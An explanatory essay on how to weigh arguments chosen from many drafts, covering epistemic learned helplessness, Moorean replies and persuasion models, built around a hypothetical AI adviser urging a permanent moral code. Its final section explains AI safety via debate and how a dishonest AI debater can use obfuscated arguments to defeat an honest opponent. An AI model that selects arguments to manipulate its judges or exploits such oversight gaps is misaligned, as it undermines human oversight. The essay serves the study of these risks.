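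Yudkowsky concedes that good authorities are more likely to know of counterevidence, which a listener can't discover just by hearing the evidence they used. He also concedes that most arguments don't reduce to pure mathematics, and that it may take decades of experience to judge how strong a step is. In the comments, the economist Robin Hanson adds that people rarely present a full technical case to an audience able to follow it, and that the arguments they present are often a small part of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agrees, but says people usually defer too much when they could partly evaluate the arguments. A later commenter thinks the danger now is that people defer too little, since popular cranks do well with audiences who wrongly believe they can follow the technical details.

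### The case for a full discount

Alexander's *epistemic learned helplessness* is the policy of not letting arguments move you where you can't tell good ones from bad. In his Slate Star Codex essay, he traces it to reading *Ages in Chaos* when he was young. The book, by Immanuel Velikovsky, proposed a drastic revision of ancient history, and it seemed so obviously correct that he could hardly be bothered to look for rebuttals. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously correct, and then the replies to them, which convinced him again, and so on for several more rounds.

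Alexander stopped believing Velikovsky because he read other cranks. Several were nearly as persuasive, but their theories were incompatible. Noah's Flood could not be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. If five authors with mutually incompatible theories all convince the same reader, at least four of them have convinced the reader of something false. This is a rough way to learn about b without knowing which theory, if any, is right. Alexander concluded that he could be talked into anything about ancient history, and decided to accept what professors of archaeology say.

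In the model's terms, Alexander judged that a and b were about equal for him in this field. The likelihood ratio is then 1 for any number of drafts, and he should keep his prior. A judge with better checks can also end up close to his prior if the search is long enough. With a thousand drafts, the judge in the table moves only from 0.20 to 0.22, even though each draft is ten times as likely to pass if the conclusion is true. Alexander has in mind opponents who are experts and have spent their lives refining a case, which is in effect a long search.

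Alexander admits that the policy has a drawback. People who never develop this helplessness are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but they are also the only ones who can discover that something everyone believes is wrong. A judge who ignores all moral arguments will keep whatever moral code they grew up with, and most codes of the past had serious faults. But moral arguments have also led people badly wrong. A law student writes in the comments that almost everyone involved in American compulsory sterilisation, up to the Supreme Court, had very convincing legal and scientific arguments for it. When the Court upheld the practice in *Buck v. Bell*, only Pierce Butler dissented, and he gave no reasons. The student can't tell whether Butler understood something the others missed or was just lucky.

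### A discount that depends on the checks

A reply to Yudkowsky's essay about the squealing brakes takes an intermediate position, that an arguer who makes a convincing case has provided some evidence for the claim. Many false claims are hard to argue for convincingly, so an arguer with ordinary resources will often fail, while true claims have convincing arguments more often. The reply argues that anyone who doesn't find true claims more convincing is being convinced by the wrong things.

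The three positions therefore differ mainly over how good the judge's checks are. The next table shows the judge's credence after hearing an argument that passes, keeping a at 0.02 and the starting credence at 0.2.

| Chance that a draft for a false conclusion passes | 1 draft | 200 drafts | 5,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 in 500 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.28 |
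| 1 in 50,000 | over 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Never | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The top row is Alexander's situation with ancient history, and the bottom row is a proof that the judge can check without error. As a rule of thumb, a search makes a check much less reliable when the number of drafts approaches 1/b. A check that lets through one bad draft in 50,000 stays almost as reliable when the arguer searches 200 drafts, but not when the arguer searches 50,000. This is why the reply's phrase about ordinary resources matters. An AI system that can write 5,000 drafts may turn a judge's good check into a poor one, even if the judge is as careful as before.

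The judge's checks on individual premises determine the ratio a/b. Suppose that arguments for false conclusions have exactly one false premise, that arguments for true conclusions have none, and that the drafts are otherwise alike. Then a/b is the rate at which the judge accepts true premises divided by the rate at which they accept false ones. A judge who accepts 90% of true premises and 9% of false ones has a ratio of 10, but few people could claim such accuracy about rights and the welfare of future generations. A judge who accepts 80% of true moral premises and 40% of false ones has a ratio of only 2, so even a single unselected draft would raise their credence only from 0.2 to 0.33.

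How carefully a judge checks an argument may depend on the effort involved. *Endogenous Persuasion with Costly Verification* (Felgenhauer 2017) studies a judge who can accept a recommendation without reading the reasoning behind it. As an example of such inattention, the paper cites a survey in which 69% of 562 trial judges reported that jurors had fallen asleep in their courts during the previous three years. In the model, an arguer who searches in private starts with a real test of the claim. If the result is unfavourable, the arguer sometimes gives up and sometimes produces empty reasoning that would support the claim whatever the facts were. The judge checks often enough to limit these empty arguments, but not every time, so some succeed.

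### What each attempt costs the arguer

The judge can't see how many drafts the adviser wrote, but may roughly know what the adviser stands to gain and how much effort each draft takes. In *Strategic Private Experimentation*, Felgenhauer and Schulte (2014) treat arguments as the results of a private search that the arguer can stop at any time. In their examples, a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and each attempt to find an argument points the right way seven times out of eight. The arguer hides unfavourable results and keeps trying as long as another attempt seems worth the effort.

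Suppose one favourable argument is enough to persuade the judge. If winning is worth four times the effort of an attempt, the arguer will give up after one failure, because a failure suggests that the claim is false and that further attempts will probably fail. An argument from this person deserves its full weight and should raise the judge's credence from 0.5 to 0.875. If winning is worth six times the effort, the arguer will give up only after two failures, and the same argument should raise the credence to only 0.81. If winning is worth eight times the effort or more, the arguer will never give up. Everyone in that position eventually finds a favourable argument, whether or not the claim is true, so the credence should stay at 0.5.

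The argument is evidence only because some arguers with a false claim would have given up before finding one. Judges can restore its value by asking for more arguments. If winning is worth six times the cost, a judge who demands two favourable arguments can have a credence of 0.95 after receiving them, though people with true claims will also fail more often. Felgenhauer and Schulte suggest that researchers have had to supply more supporting analyses because computers made each one easier to run. They note that appendices grew from about 6% of an average paper in the economics journal *Econometrica* in 1985 to 21% in 2009.

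In Felgenhauer and Schulte's model, no number of arguments can persuade a rational judge if attempts cost nothing, because the arguer can keep trying until they have as many favourable arguments as the judge requires. Even when attempts cost something, an arguer with a great deal at stake may be unable to persuade a judge who has time to hear only a limited number of arguments. Felgenhauer and Schulte think this may explain why scientific communities restrict which methods count. The restriction makes favourable results harder to find, and so more informative.

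An arguer with more at stake can be more informative. *Bayesian persuasion with private experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Loerke, 2017) models an arguer who designs the tests and can hide the results. In this model, the judge gets better information than if all testing were public, and makes better decisions as the arguer's stakes rise. A judge who knows that bad results may be missing will demand a more exacting test, and an arguer with more to gain will take the trouble to run one. But this requires a judge who can tell an exacting test from an easy one, and it is unclear whether a judge can do that when the test is whether a moral premise seems right.

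### Approval from people who have studied the argument

A judge who doesn't trust their own checks might ask what other people think, especially those who know the argument well. But those people may be a selected group too. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes a post by the economist Philip Trammell that describes how this happens. People who meet an unusual claim hear a first round of arguments. Those who find the arguments weak lose interest, while the rest hear a second round, and so on. Luck affects who stays, since an argument can strike a person as somewhat stronger or weaker than it is. After a few rounds, most of the people left are believers, whether or not the claim is true.

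Suppose a thousand people hear the adviser's five premises in order, and at each premise a fifth of those still listening reject it and leave. About 410 people hear the last premise, and 328 accept it. The adviser can then truthfully say that 80% of those who heard the whole argument agree with it, though only about a third of the original thousand accepted every premise.

Trammell thinks the effect on the believers is worse. The people who left rejected different premises, and most listeners accept any given premise. So nearly everyone who knows the reply to a particular sceptic's objection thinks the objection is mistaken. This can make the believers feel very secure.

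A reply on the same page compares the process to advance-fee fraud, where an implausible opening drives away anyone who might cause trouble later. A movement with some weak early steps will hear fewer objections to its later ones. Nobody has to plan this, because movements that happen to work this way are more likely to last.

Another reader, Raemon, objects that the quality of criticism is also evidence. He had held back from accepting arguments about the dangers of AI because he could imagine a clever arguer convincing him even if they were wrong. Over four years he changed his mind, partly because the critics he read didn't seem to understand the main points. Andy Masley, whom the follow-up post *The main way I've seen people turn ideologically crazy* quotes at length, thinks this kind of inference misleads people. Most people know little about any unusual idea, so most criticism of it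 will be bad whether the idea is right or wrong, and the likelihood ratio of a bad criticism is close to 1. Masley recommends finding the best-informed critics and ignoring the rest. If even they argue badly, that is better evidence for the idea, though a judge has to recognise who the best-informed critics are.

One commenter doubts that this advice suits ideas that would be imposed on everyone. Most people couldn't properly explain why nobody should take their car, but their objection still counts. Likewise, someone who can't say which premise in the argument for fixing K is false may still have an interest in being able to revise the code they live under.

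### Why a perfect correction is out of reach

Judges who want to handle selection correctly have to consider everything the speaker might say and why. Abram Demski, who works on the mathematics of reasoning agents, argues that this is impossible in general even with an honest speaker. He presents the result as a theorem or conjecture, with a sketch of a proof. According to Demski, no listener who updates by the rules of probability can meet all four of these conditions:

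- *Rich hypotheses*: the listener gives some probability to every speaker whose statements a computer program could produce one after another.
- *Trust*: if the speaker states something, the listener becomes certain of it. The speaker may leave things out but never lies.
- *Minimal consistency*: the listener's credences in a claim and its denial never add up to more than 1.
- *Computable beliefs*: a computer program could work out the listener's credence in any claim.

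The proof uses an imaginary speaker who lists the theorems of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. A program can do this by working through all possible proofs, so a listener who considers a rich enough set of hypotheses gives some probability from the start to the speaker doing this. As the predicted theorems arrive one after another, the listener's probability that the speaker will eventually state every theorem can rise above 0.5. Since the listener also believes whatever the speaker states, they must already have a credence above 0.5 in every theorem, including those the speaker won't reach for a million years. By minimal consistency, their credence in the denial of any theorem is below 0.5.

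A program that computed these credences could therefore separate the statements the axioms prove from those they refute, by checking whether each credence is above or below 0.5. Logicians have long known that no program can do this for every such statement. The listener's beliefs are therefore not computable, and one of the four conditions must be dropped.

The difficulty arises because the listener considers such a wide range of speakers. A listener who allows for only a few policies, as in the example of the three reported heads, can quickly calculate the right answer. The proof therefore doesn't show that selected arguments are worthless or that every correction for selection fails. It also doesn't establish how large an error a practical approximation would make. Nor does it address bias in particular, since its imaginary speaker has no target conclusion and eventually includes every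 theorem.

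## Rejecting an argument without finding its flaw

The judge has no reliable figures to correct for the adviser's selection. But the judge may be surer that fixing K is wrong than that all five premises are true, and may reject the argument for that reason without being able to say which premise is false. Philosophers call this a Moorean response, after G. E. Moore, an early twentieth-century Cambridge philosopher who answered sceptics this way. Whether the response is reasonable or just obstinate depends largely on what the judge knew before hearing the adviser.

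### Moore's pencil

Moore's colleague Bertrand Russell held that people do not know for certain such things as that this is a pencil, or that another person is conscious. Moore took Russell's case to rest on four assumptions:

1. People don't know such things immediately.
2. Such things don't follow logically from anything people do know immediately.
3. If so, belief in them must rest on an argument from analogy or from past experience.
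4. What rests on an argument of that kind is never certain knowledge.

Moore replied that he was more certain that he knew this was a pencil than that any one of the four assumptions was true, let alone all four. McPherson (2009), in *Moorean Arguments and Moral Revisionism*, points out that this doesn't locate Russell's mistake. Someone rebutting an argument ordinarily attacks a premise and explains what is wrong with it, but Moore gave a competing argument that there must be a mistake somewhere. He did suspect the fourth assumption, as Fantl notes in *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, but his reply didn't depend on being right about that.

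The judge can answer the adviser in the same form:

1. If all five of the adviser's premises are true, it is right to fix K permanently.
2. It is not right to fix K permanently.
3. Therefore at least one of the five premises is false.

The adviser has to grant the first step, because it only restates that the original argument is valid. The disagreement is about the second. The *Moorean response* is to reject some premise of a valid argument because the conclusion is less credible than the premises taken together. This comparison uses the credences the judge had before noticing the conflict, since consistent credences never rank a conclusion below the premises that together imply it.

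Thomas Kelly's paper "Moorean Facts and Belief Revision" (2005) turns Moore's remark into the rule that a Moorean response is good if it is more reasonable to keep the common-sense belief than to accept all the sceptic's premises. Kelly calls this close to trivial, but thinks it shows that the sceptic cannot win. The rule is about what is reasonable rather than what feels certain, since people can be extremely confident of something only because they want it to be true. McPherson accepts the rule but finds it of little help in the hard cases, where the dispute is about which of two conflicting claims has better support.

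### Running the adviser's argument backwards

If the judge keeps a credence of 0.2 in the conclusion, Adams's bound requires the uncertainties of the five premises to add up to at least 0.8, so at least one premise should have a credence of 0.84 or less. The judge gave every premise 0.9, so at least one of those ratings is too high, and the judge can know this without knowing which one.

The true correction is probably larger, because an average credence of 0.84 in the premises is enough only if no two of them could be false together. If the premises are independent and nothing else supports the conclusion, a credence of 0.2 in the conclusion requires an average of about 0.72 in the premises. A judge who stays at 0.2 is therefore considerably lowering their confidence in premises that had seemed acceptable.

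An adviser will naturally ask which premise is false. Even a judge who somehow learned for certain that fixing K is wrong, and therefore that at least one premise is false, might be unable to say which. If the premises were independent and the judge had given each a probability of 0.9, each would still be about 76% likely to be true.

None of this shows that the judge *should* keep the credence of 0.2. The judge's opinions about the premises conflict with the judge's opinion about the conclusion, and nothing so far favours either. One even-handed way to resolve the conflict is to treat the two as independent, rule out the one impossible combination (all five premises true and the conclusion false), and rescale the remaining probabilities. The credence in the conclusion then rises from 0.2 to 0.38, and the credence in each premise falls from 0.9 to 0.81.

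### What selection adds

The adviser picked these five premises to suit this judge, so the judge probably rates them too highly. But the judge doubts the conclusion because earlier generations were confident in codes that allowed slavery, and the adviser's selection of premises doesn't weaken that reason for doubt.

The next table repeats the even-handed calculation for a judge who marks the premises down before weighing them against the conclusion.

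| Credence each premise deserves, allowing for selection | Chance that all five are true | Resulting credence in the conclusion | Resulting credence in each premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (no allowance) | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.65 |

A modest markdown brings the judge's credence in the conclusion most of the way back to 0.2, because it applies five times. The earlier model of the search, which started from error rates that a real judge doesn't know, gave different figures, but the effect was in the same direction. No markdown, however heavy, lowers the credence below 0.2. Knowing that the adviser searched gives the judge a reason to be less impressed by the premises but not, by itself, a reason to think that fixing K is wrong.

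The calculation also shows that to stay close to 0.2, the judge needs a reason independent of the adviser's choices to doubt the conclusion. A judge who had never thought about K and answered 0.2 out of unease would have much less to weigh against the premises.

### Arguments that seem flawless

Fantl defends a bolder claim, that people can sometimes go on *knowing* something after meeting an argument against it in which they can find no fault. To make the claim precise, he first defines what it is to be open-minded towards a particular argument. There are three conditions:

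- Bias, fear, wishful thinking and the like do not dispose you against being persuaded.
- You are not disposed to break the norms of careful enquiry without good reason, for example by refusing to read anything from the other side.
- You are willing to be significantly persuaded if, after spending significant time on the argument, you find its steps compelling and can't locate a flaw.

The third condition matters most. Fantl calls his account Platonic because speakers in Plato's dialogues often insist that one must either refute an argument or accept it. Adeimantus fails the third condition because he could not find a flaw in Socrates' argument but still would not accept it, though few people would call him prejudiced.

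Fantl illustrates it with a dispute about the Kennedy assassination. Lee Harvey Oswald's rifle took 2.3 seconds to reload and fire, so one familiar argument is that three shots would have taken 6.9 seconds, more than the 5.6 that the official account allows. The standard answer is that timing starts with the first shot, so three shots require only two reloads, which take 4.6 seconds. Someone might grant that this answer looks right, admit to having no reply, and still refuse to reconsider at all. This person may be calm, careful and willing to admit they can be wrong, but it would be bizarre for them to claim a completely open mind.

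The closed-minded person in that example is wrong, but Fantl argues that the same attitude is right in other cases. Zeno of Elea argued in the fifth century BC that nothing moves. To cross a room you must first get halfway, then cover half of what remains, and so on without end, so it seems that you can never arrive. Many people can't say what is wrong with this argument but still know that they cross rooms. The same goes for trick proofs that 1 equals 0, and for a conjuror who seems to produce a rabbit from an empty hat.

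Fantl argues that someone can know an argument's conclusion is false without finding the flaw, even when the argument convinces many people. This matters for arguments about ethics and politics, which persuade far more people than Zeno's do. In his example, a murderer learns that someone else's fingerprints are on the weapon. The murderer can't explain the fingerprints, which would persuade most people that the murderer was innocent, but remembers the crime and so still knows who did it. Other people find the argument convincing because they lack the evidence of that memory. Cases are harder when many people would still be convinced even if they had all the believer's evidence, but Fantl thinks the believer can sometimes still know the truth in these cases too. He argues that for any controversial truth that somebody knows, there could easily be an apparently flawless argument against it.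 If so, meeting such an argument is not very surprising and is only weak evidence against the belief.

Rejecting an argument without finding its flaw is particularly reasonable when the argument was selected. If an adviser has thousands of drafts to choose from, the judge should expect to hear an argument that seems flawless whether or not its conclusion is true. John Stuart Mill disagreed. He held that a person who cannot refute the reasons on the other side has no ground for preferring either opinion and should suspend judgment. Mill's rule would be dangerous against an opponent who can search through enough drafts, because that opponent could make the judge suspend judgment about almost anything.

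Fantl admits that the practice feels worse to the person making the argument. If you tell me that every step of my argument seems plausible but you just don't buy it, I will find this wholly unsatisfying, and it is awkward to claim a right that I resent others using. His defence also applies only when you know the conclusion is false. The judge in the running example has a credence of 0.8 that fixing K is wrong, which is well short of knowledge, so the defence doesn't entitle the judge to dismiss the argument outright. The judge can keep most of the original doubt, as in the table, but has to give the argument some weight.

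### Can it help to be an amateur?

Fantl argues that an amateur can be better placed than an expert to keep a belief in the face of a clever argument. Someone who knows no statistics should not be surprised to find a misleading statistical argument convincing, so their failure to find a flaw is very weak evidence that the argument is sound. A statistician's failure would be stronger evidence. Fantl's examples include pooled analyses of experiments that seem to show psychic powers. A person who can't assess these analyses may still know that there are no such powers, provided that the belief rests on evidence they can assess, such as a lifetime in which nobody has read their mind.

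Fantl thinks it is important for academic authors to present the opposing case fully, because doing so trains readers in the skills they need to evaluate the author's own argument. A reader who has those skills and still finds no flaw can't dismiss the argument so easily.

One objection to this view is that an amateur's sense that something is obvious may not be based on a fair sample of the evidence, which would make it unreliable even when it happens to be right. A reflective amateur can also see that an expert who found no flaw in the same argument would have to become less confident, and might wonder why not having done the work should excuse an amateur from doing the same. If an expert and a novice both know something and then meet an argument that neither can fault, it would be strange for the expert to lose that knowledge while the novice, who understands less, keeps it.

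Fantl thinks amateurs should distrust their own reactions to arguments they lack the skill to assess. An amateur can therefore reply that the argument was always going to look good to someone like them, and that an expert would presumably find the flaw. This reply is fair if the amateur's belief really was knowledge and they haven't heard that the experts can't find the flaw either. Hearing that gives them a different kind of evidence, and the reply no longer works.

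Often the amateur is justified in holding firm for a simpler reason. Someone who reads an article by tobacco-company scientists denying that smoking causes cancer may be unable to fault its statistics. But they know that medical researchers agree that smoking does cause cancer, and they know who paid for the article. Knowing what the experts think and what motives the scientists had protects the reader from being misled considerably better than ignorance would.

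Being an amateur gives the judge of the adviser's argument little reason to reject it. The premises about rights and welfare rely on ordinary moral ideas that the judge uses every day, and moral philosophy has no consensus comparable to the one about smoking. But the judge does know something about the adviser's motive and the history of moral codes.

### The dogmatism paradox

If people may ignore an argument because they know its conclusion is false, it seems they may ignore far too much. Saul Kripke turned this worry into a paradox, which Gilbert Harman discussed in print in 1973. Suppose a traveller knows that the train leaves at nine. Evidence for any other time is then misleading, since it points to something false. It seems sensible to disregard evidence known to be misleading, so the traveller can decide in advance to disregard the departures board if it shows a different time. By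 the same reasoning, anyone who knows anything can disregard all future evidence against what they know.

Harman answers that new evidence can destroy the knowledge that was supposed to justify ignoring it. Before looking at the board, the traveller knows that the train leaves at nine. After seeing "9.40", the traveller no longer knows this, and so no longer knows that the board is misleading.

Fantl agrees that this can happen but denies that it always does. When the person still has the knowledge, he accepts the conclusion that most philosophers want to avoid, that someone who knows an argument is misleading should normally be unwilling to lose any confidence because of it. But people who wrongly think they know something will apply the same rule. One can reply that misapplying a rule doesn't make it false, but a true rule can still be unhelpful. "If the mushroom is safe, you can eat it"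 is correct, but it doesn't help people who can't identify mushrooms.

Harman's answer also doesn't explain why a traveller should look at the board, since one who never looks never loses the knowledge. Degrees of belief help to explain this. A traveller who is 99% sure of the time still has a 1% chance of missing the train. Looking is worthwhile because it takes almost no effort and the traveller can trust themselves to read a timetable correctly. A judge facing a skilled adviser can't be so sure of responding correctly. A judge who expects to be persuaded more than the argument deserves, and who can't correct for this afterwards, may do better not to listen. This reason for refusing is stronger for selected arguments than for departure boards, but it depends on the judge's weakness rather than on the judge already knowing the answer.

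### Less secure than hands

Moore's most famous proof of the external world was to hold up his hands. One could reply similarly to *moral error theory*, the view that nothing is right or wrong, by saying that torturing innocent children for fun is wrong and that the theory is therefore false. McPherson thinks this reply is much weaker than Moore's, although most people are as sure that such torture is wrong as they are that hands exist.

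McPherson compares Moore's reply to settling a restaurant bill. Two friends add up their shares and get different totals. If both know that one of them is much better at arithmetic, they can accept that person's total without finding the other's mistake, because they have indirect evidence about how good each calculation is. He proposes that Moore's reply works the same way, and he names five indicators of which side has the better support. In the table, the columns for hands and cruelty follow his discussion, and the last column applies these indicators to the judge's doubt about K.

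| Indicator | "I have hands", against scepticism | "Cruelty to children is wrong", against error theory | "Fixing K is wrong", against the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Extremely high | Extremely high | Moderate |
| Ordinary people who accept the challenger's view | Hardly any | A fair number | Probably many, since people often want their own code to last for ever |
| Beliefs that would have to change | Nearly all beliefs about the world | All moral beliefs, but few others | Few |
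| Fit with trusted methods of enquiry | Scepticism would undermine perception and science | Error theory leaves both intact | Trusted methods allow for later correction, which favours the doubt |
| Explanations that would discredit the belief | Few credible ones | Many credible ones | Some, such as fear of change |

McPherson worries most about the last row. People's moral disagreements track how they live, and disgust can influence their verdicts. They also adjust their values to suit their interests, like the union leader whose views change after a promotion to management. Harman suggested that people think harming others is worse than failing to help them because of an unspoken bargain between rich and poor, in which the rich had little to gain from a strong duty to help. McPherson's argument requires only that several of these explanations be credible, not that any be correct. Nobody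 has a comparable explanation of why people would mistakenly believe they have hands.

Other philosophers are more confident. Fuqua (2021), in *Ethical Mooreanism*, argues that some moral claims are on a par with Moore's and are better supported than the combined premises of any sceptical argument against them. The dissertation *Metaethical Mooreanism*, which replies to McPherson, argues that evolutionary debunking arguments need so many controversial assumptions that, taken together, these are less credible than the moral facts they threaten. Sampson likewise defends Moorean replies to error theory against objections that appeal to evidence of mistakes in our reasoning. By contrast, *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense* disputes the claim that common-sense claims are more plausible than philosophical ones. It also disputes Kelly's view that judgments about particular cases should take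 priority when they conflict with general principles.

Most of this dispute is about whether morality as a whole could be an illusion. The adviser is not a sceptic about morality, which helps the judge. McPherson stresses that the indicators are comparative, and the adviser's premises about rights and right action are moral convictions too, so whatever discredits moral intuition in general discredits them along with the judge's doubt. The premise that later people are better off under K is especially open to doubt, because every generation would like to think that its own code is the best. The judge's conviction would be less secure than the belief that a pencil exists, but it only has to hold up against the adviser's five premises.

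### Would the same reply have protected slavery?

A plantation owner in the 1820s might have heard this argument: it is wrong to sell a child away from parents who have done no harm; you sold such a child last spring; therefore you acted wrongly. The owner might have found no fault with either premise, but felt far surer of having done nothing wrong than of the premises, and so concluded that there must be a mistake somewhere. This reasoning has the same form as the judge's reply to the adviser. If that reply is legitimate, it seems it would also have protected slavery and most other practices that people have since come to condemn.

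The form alone doesn't make the reply legitimate, though. The owner's conviction was strong, but it does badly on the other indicators. The owner made money from slavery, which would explain very well why the owner approved of it, whether or not it was wrong. Most of the neighbours who agreed made money from it too, and the people they enslaved did not agree. The owner would have applied the first premise to any other family without hesitation. McPherson makes a similar point about a believer in astrology who is so confident that no new information would change their mind. Moore's reply still fails when such a person repeats it word for word.

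This answer doesn't resolve every case. Someone who lived far from slavery, didn't profit from it and had never heard anyone question it might have done fairly well on most of the indicators. McPherson grants that a person in the seventeenth century could reasonably have been sure that a slab of granite was solid throughout, though physicists later found that such things are mostly empty space. A Moorean response can be reasonable and still be wrong, and people who rely on it will be slower to accept sound moral arguments as well as unsound ones.

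People who reject an argument this way also have trouble telling which kind of case they are in. In *A Moorean defense of the omnivore?*, McPherson considers meat-eaters who answer Tom Regan's and James Rachels's arguments for vegetarianism as Moore would, by saying they are surer that eating meat is permissible than that every premise is true. McPherson argues that we shouldn't assume all replies of this kind are equally good. Most meat-eaters enjoy meat and grew up eating it among people who did the same, so their conviction shares at least some of the weaknesses of the plantation owner's.

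The history of slavery supports the judge's refusal to make K permanent. If an earlier generation that accepted slavery had been able to make its code permanent, the abolitionists' arguments would have come too late. Refusing also lets people reconsider the question when they have better arguments. If the adviser is right, K may decay in the meantime and leave later people worse off. But people could still reverse a mistaken refusal as long as K survived, whereas they could not undo a decision to make it permanent.

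### Convictions that came from earlier arguments

The judge's doubt, treated so far as independent of any arguer, may itself have come from one. Perhaps a campaigner against permanent codes, who had searched just as hard as the adviser for acceptable premises, spoke to the judge ten years ago, and the judge has since forgotten the speech but kept the opinion. The Moorean response would then protect whichever selected argument the judge heard first. McPherson mentions a general worry of this kind, that powerful people have an interest in what the rest of us think is right and the means to influence it.

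The remedy is to discount the earlier argument as well. Suppose the judge's credence that fixing K is right was 0.5 before the campaigner's argument reduced it to 0.2. That treats the argument as four times as probable if fixing K is wrong as if it is right. If the ratio should have been only 1.5 after allowing for selection, the credence should have been 0.4. When the adviser appears, the even-handed calculation, with each premise marked down to 0.8, gives 0.27 for a judge who starts at 0.2, but 0.50 for one who starts at 0.4.

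Most people can't reconstruct where their moral opinions came from, so this correction will be rough. It is easier when the conviction rests on something the judge can check. For example, anyone can check that past societies were confident in moral codes that permitted slavery, and the evidence comes from many people who had no view about K. Even so, a judge who learned the history from the campaigner should ask whether the campaigner also mentioned codes that people abandoned and later wished they had kept.

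### Refusal and stubbornness

Two judges might both tell the adviser that one of the premises must be false but that they can't say which. One of them may be reasonable and the other stubborn. Fantl discusses a person who believes that vaccinations cause autism and who finds what looks like a flaw in every argument against this. This person may be sincerely willing to give way to a flawless argument but never meet one. But if they find flaws only in their opponents' arguments, skill at spotting flaws can't be the explanation, and a wish to protect the belief probably is.

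A similar check works for someone who finds no flaw in the argument. A reasonable judge who met an equally plausible argument that fixing K would be monstrous, chosen from as many drafts, would lower their confidence in its premises too. A stubborn judge takes the selection into account only when they dislike the conclusion.

A reasonable judge who keeps a credence near 0.2 in the conclusion has to trust the five premises less, including when they appear in other arguments. The fifth premise, that an act is right if it makes later people better off and violates nobody's rights, could also support building a reservoir or changing school funding. A judge who has cut their credence in that premise to 0.73 should be somewhat less sure of it in those cases too. If the judge doubts it only in response to the adviser's argument, and still relies on it as before to justify the reservoir, they haven't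 really lowered their credence in it.

Finally, the reasonable judge's doubt rests on two beliefs that could be false. The judge thinks that codes tend to improve when people are free to revise them, and that confident generations have usually been wrong about something serious. Evidence that revision has made codes worse about as often as better would weaken the doubt, even if the five premises looked the same as before. The judge would be stubborn to keep a credence of 0.2 after the adviser produced that evidence from records the judge can check.

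## Debate: what an opponent can and cannot expose

So far the judge has had to assess the adviser's argument without help. A second AI system, as capable as the adviser and rewarded for exposing mistakes, could search for flaws as hard as the adviser searched for arguments. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems this way. Two systems answer the same question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true, useful information. The debate is zero-sum, but both systems may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a lie.

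Irving and colleagues propose a method called *debate* to reward honest answers during training. People who use the trained system later can simply ask it a question. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They think only experiments can show where this claim holds.

### Following one error down

One example is counting prime numbers. Suppose the arguer says there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are actually 168. The arguer must then say how many are in each half of the range, and claims 95 below 500 and 75 above. The judge checks that these add up to 170. The opponent has counted too, knows that the second figure should be 73, and challenges it. The arguer then has to split the upper half in the same way, and the process repeats on whichever half the opponent challenges. After about ten rounds only one number is left, and the judge checks whether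 it is prime.

An arguer who claims a wrong total for 1,000 numbers has to put the error in some part each time the total is split, and the opponent can keep challenging that part until one number is left. The judge does some addition and tests that number. The full case for the right answer covers all 1,000 numbers, but the debate explores only the part where the two sides disagree. The opponent also has to expose only one flaw, whereas speakers in competitive debating lose marks for every point they leave unanswered.

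If the opponent can always find the error, a judge can check a long argument by reading very little of it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers an arguer who writes down the result of every step in a long computation, and an opponent with unlimited computing power who names one step as wrong. For a computation of a million steps, the judge has to read only about 23 bits (symbols that are either 0 or 1). Twenty of them identify the disputed step, and the other three give its result and its two inputs.

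### What an opponent adds to the judge's checks

Debate should help against selected arguments because it makes the judge's checks stricter. In the earlier model of the search, a draft for a false conclusion had one chance in 500 of passing, and an argument chosen from 200 drafts left the judge with a credence of 0.43. Suppose an opponent exposes the flaw in nine out of ten of the bad arguments that would have fooled the judge, and does no damage to good ones. A draft for a false conclusion then has one chance in 5,000 of passing, and the judge's credence should rise to 0.86.

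Some flaws are easy to expose once somebody has a reason to look. An opponent who notices that "securing" K changes meaning between premises can demand a definition, and any definition the adviser gives will make some premise look doubtful. If the adviser mentions three towns that did well under K, the opponent can name the 27 that didn't.

An opponent is less useful when no premise is clearly wrong. A challenge to any one of the adviser's five premises will probably fail, even though there is a fair chance that at least one of them is false. Irving and colleagues suggest making debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the arguer overstated it. But an adviser who claims exactly 0.9 for each premise has overstated nothing, and the chance that at least one premise is false still grows with each premise added.

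A capable adviser can also adapt to the opponent. If it can practise against a copy of the opponent, it will keep only the drafts that the copy can't refute. Selection then favours arguments whose flaws the opponent can't find, just as it favoured premises that looked right to the judge.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In 2020 Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, described a kind of argument that defeats an honest opponent. An *obfuscated argument* contains a flaw that both sides know is there but neither can locate. Their illustration uses RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits that is the product of two secret primes. A computer can quickly show that a number of this size is not prime, without finding its factors. Finding the factors is so much harder that people have built encryption on the difficulty. Suppose a dishonest arguer claims that RSA-2048 is prime, and argues as follows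 for some number X that doesn't divide it:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. It has no prime factor above X, apart from itself.

Therefore it is prime.

The opponent has run the quick test, so it knows that the conclusion and at least one of the premises are false, but it doesn't know which premise. An opponent who could always tell which premise was false could factor the number by asking the same question about smaller and smaller ranges. If the opponent guesses, the arguer can split the chosen range again, and almost every small range the judge ends up checking will contain no factor.

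The judge can't easily tell this debate from one in which the arguer is honest. An honest arguer would say that the quick test shows RSA-2048 is not prime, and would offer a proof that the test works. A dishonest opponent can reply that one of the proof's premises must be wrong, though it can't say which. In both debates, one side says that a complicated argument is probably sound, and the other says that it probably contains a mistake somewhere. Any step the judge checks will be right in the honest argument and almost always right in the dishonest one.

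Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to cause trouble in practice. The honest side could explain that checking a proof about primality tests is far easier than finding the factors of a huge number, so failing to find a mistake in the proof is much stronger evidence than failing to find the factors. With other arguments the judge has no such hint, and mathematicians have sometimes believed faulty proofs for years.

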